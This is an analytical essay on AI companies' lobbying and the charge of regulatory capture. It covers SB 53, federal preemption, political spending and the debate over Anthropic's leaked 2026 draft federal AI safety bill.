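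KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that a year later Anthropic became the first large AI company to back the bill's much milder successor, SB 53. Anthropic praised it for exempting start-ups and smaller companies that "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". OpenAI asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of the state's own requirements. Amodei said Anthropic had helped with a stronger draft, but the sponsor had to compromise so that another large company would at least stay neutral.

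If that is right, the companies had something close to a joint veto over California's SB 53, and they used it to weaken the law. A company that wanted the law to keep out competitors would have asked for more duties and a lower threshold.

The two companies were still on opposite sides in 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and several AI safety groups supported a bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement more like the one in Illinois. People who accuse "big AI" of wanting regulation treat the two companies as one lobby, although they have spent two years lobbying against each other.

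### Override of state laws

OpenAI has been more consistent about wanting Congress to override state laws. It asked the White House for this in March 2025, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and Google made a similar request. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal legislation described the override in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models.

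In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The New York Times* against a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation and asked Congress for transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the freeze from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

Replacing state laws with a weak federal one would mainly save the largest companies money, and it wouldn't keep anyone out of the market. The companies requesting this are asking for less regulation, although their critics say they want more.

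### Political spending

Political spending has mostly supported the same position. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes separate state rules for AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections.

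In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised more than six times as much.

Andreessen had warned that executives such as OpenAI's wanted a government-protected cartel. But Brockman, OpenAI's president, joined start-up investors in paying for a campaign against AI regulation, which would be odd if he thought regulation would protect OpenAI from start-ups. He gave his own money, not the company's, but he would be among those who gained most from such a cartel.

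Anthropic's spending fits the accusation better, since the company paid to elect people who would regulate its industry. Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei published an essay calling for federal rules. Investors may have expected the rules to help Anthropic, but share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise is weak evidence of this. The evidence would be stronger if the shares of smaller AI companies had fallen at the same time.

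### Requests that would hamper competitors

Some requests do fit the accusation, most clearly those about China. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and suggested that governments consider banning Chinese models that create security risks. Anthropic has long campaigned for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese developers make many of the best free models, so both requests could reduce competition, whether or not they improve security.

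The Advanced AI Framework, a public proposal that Anthropic (2026) released in June, recommends official channels through which leading developers would warn the government and one another about "distillation attacks". Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, which is much cheaper than starting from nothing. There is a security reason to stop it, because someone could use it to copy dangerous abilities without the safeguards, but it is also one way that trailing developers catch up with the leaders.

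The framework's general duties would do much less to protect large AI companies from competition, because a start-up would be free of them until it was very large. They apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies this would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

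Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, objects that Amodei keeps asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company. Even if start-ups are exempt, a company can gain from making its own rules mandatory, because it already follows them and its closest rivals may not.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The public could then compare what the company had given legislators with what it had proposed openly. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

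The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The process would have worked as follows:

1. A developer hires an independent evaluator that has registered with the Commerce Department. The developer may pay the evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
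2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk reports it to the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. The department asks a federal court to block the model and has to make its own detailed case.
4. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and must consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

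Under the proposal, no other federal agency or official could have suspended a model. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not state laws on matters such as child safety and civil rights, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The draft was weaker than the public framework in several ways.

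| Issue | Anthropic's public framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models | Government standards for evaluators, possibly with licences and ratings | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Who pays them | Government or a common industry fund, to keep evaluators independent | The developer may pay |
| Who can block a model | Several options, including temporary orders before a court rules | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
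| State laws | Override only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Override of several kinds of frontier AI law |

AI safety advocates were the harshest critics of Anthropic's bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill required a judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it running.

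Hashim also objected that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also have overridden state laws, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. He praised its provisions on company security and its ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research, which he thought improved on the FRONTIER Act.

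Another weakness of the harm threshold is that it suits dangers people can see coming, while the nuclear comparison is mostly about unlikely but enormous disasters. The one-in-a-thousand risk in the earlier illustration amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, 2,000 times the draft's figure of 50, but a judge could still reasonably find that it wasn't "imminent".

### The company's answer

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. Cimino said the draft translated the framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to narrow the override so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court's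 role as a guard against abuse but accepted that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The harm threshold came from California law, and he said it was probably time to reconsider it.

Cimino had compared blocking a model to dealing with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz objected that these are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

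Cimino also cited the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for overriding state law. The Act keeps states from regulating the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but it requires the plants to have a federal licence instead. Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws without creating a federal licence. The nuclear precedent supports the position in Anthropic's public framework that Congress should override state laws only if it passes a stronger law.

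In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the draft's faults. He wrote that his team shouldn't have packaged it to look like a complete bill and that the override was too broad. He said he hadn't read it because he didn't consider it a serious attempt to pass a law, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei promised that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods to slow down AI that improves itself, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states.

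He also gave a reason for involving courts that is unrelated to Anthropic's profits. He argued that officials who can block a model at will tend to be careless about what they approve, while those who must justify each decision to a judge become more rigorous. This is a fair argument for making officials give reasons, but not for having the judge ignore their expertise or weigh the harm on only one side.

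### Two kinds of capture

"Regulatory capture" can refer to two opposite complaints, as the draft bill shows. LeCun and Sacks fear rules so strict that only rich companies can follow them. Hashim and Calvin fear weak rules that bind nobody, combined with a federal override that removes stronger ones. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls the second kind "corrosive" capture.

A company can't easily use the same provision both to keep rivals out and to lighten its own burden. Keeping rivals out requires demanding tests and firm enforcement. If developers can choose and pay a lenient evaluator, newcomers can too, and the evaluation stops almost nobody. Most of the draft's disputed provisions would have lightened the burden on every covered developer, so if they are evidence of either kind of capture, it is the second.

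Some critics still considered it the first kind. In *一份秘密草案背后*, an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, Chen (2026) argues that companies already involved could adapt at the lowest cost, while newcomers would have to pay an extremely high price to enter. But Chen also notes that the framework's thresholds would exclude most start-ups. If the bill used the same thresholds, a newcomer would face those costs only after becoming one of the world's largest AI companies.

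The judge's duty to consider harm to users would have favoured incumbents more directly because, like the test of expected benefits in the July FRONTIER Act, it would have protected the most popular models.

The two complaints call for different remedies. If rules are too expensive for newcomers, legislators can raise thresholds or pay for the tests. If rules are too weak, the remedy is stricter evaluators and a regulator that can act quickly. People who hear both complaints described only as "capture" may choose the wrong remedy. For example, someone who fears a cartel might support a federal override, which most of the largest companies have asked for.

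### How the influence works

Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules than about excessive ones. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

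They also described how the influence works. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what officials regard as the problem, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information that officials need. Seven mentioned the high status of people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

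These numbers are counts of the experts who raised each subject, so they don't measure how much influence each channel has. Seventeen people are also too few to represent the field, and they spoke before the fights of 2025 and 2026. But the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting matters to anyone who relies on lobbying records, because a company that has persuaded officials to worry about one danger instead of another may never need to ask for a particular clause.

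According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI companies are well placed to do this because legislators know they lack expertise and seek it from experts, who often work for the dominant companies. Academics don't always provide an independent check. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that future rules might affect. One of the five was a vice president at Meta.

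*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that companies can control what regulators know through public comments alone. The paper examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests about AI to see whether businesses were overwhelming officials with technical material. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Companies may have less need to cite evidence in public if they can explain their views in private meetings.

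### What lobbying records leave out

American lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not what it asked for. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, but these figures don't show whether it lobbied for or against licensing.

The public knows about OpenAI's paper on the EU's AI Act because journalists obtained it from officials, and about Anthropic's draft because someone leaked it. In both cases, the company asked for less regulation in private than it supported in public, either before or afterward. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they may be unusual, since people have little reason to leak documents that match a company's public position.

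Even complete records wouldn't reveal motives. Anthropic might have wanted a judge involved because it feared the government would treat it unfairly. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal export-control order had led it to take two of its models offline for everyone. Anthropic might also have wanted fewer of its releases blocked. An executive can have both motives without knowing which is stronger. Tran and colleagues also cite Carpenter's warning that a rule can match what one group wants even if that group hasn't captured the regulator.

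The right to challenge an order in court would protect Anthropic, but a self-interested request can still be a good one. This right would protect start-ups even more, because they have fewer friends in government and less money to survive an unfair suspension. Congress could keep the right and fix the draft's main faults by letting the Commerce Department suspend a model for a few days before a hearing, and by requiring the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.
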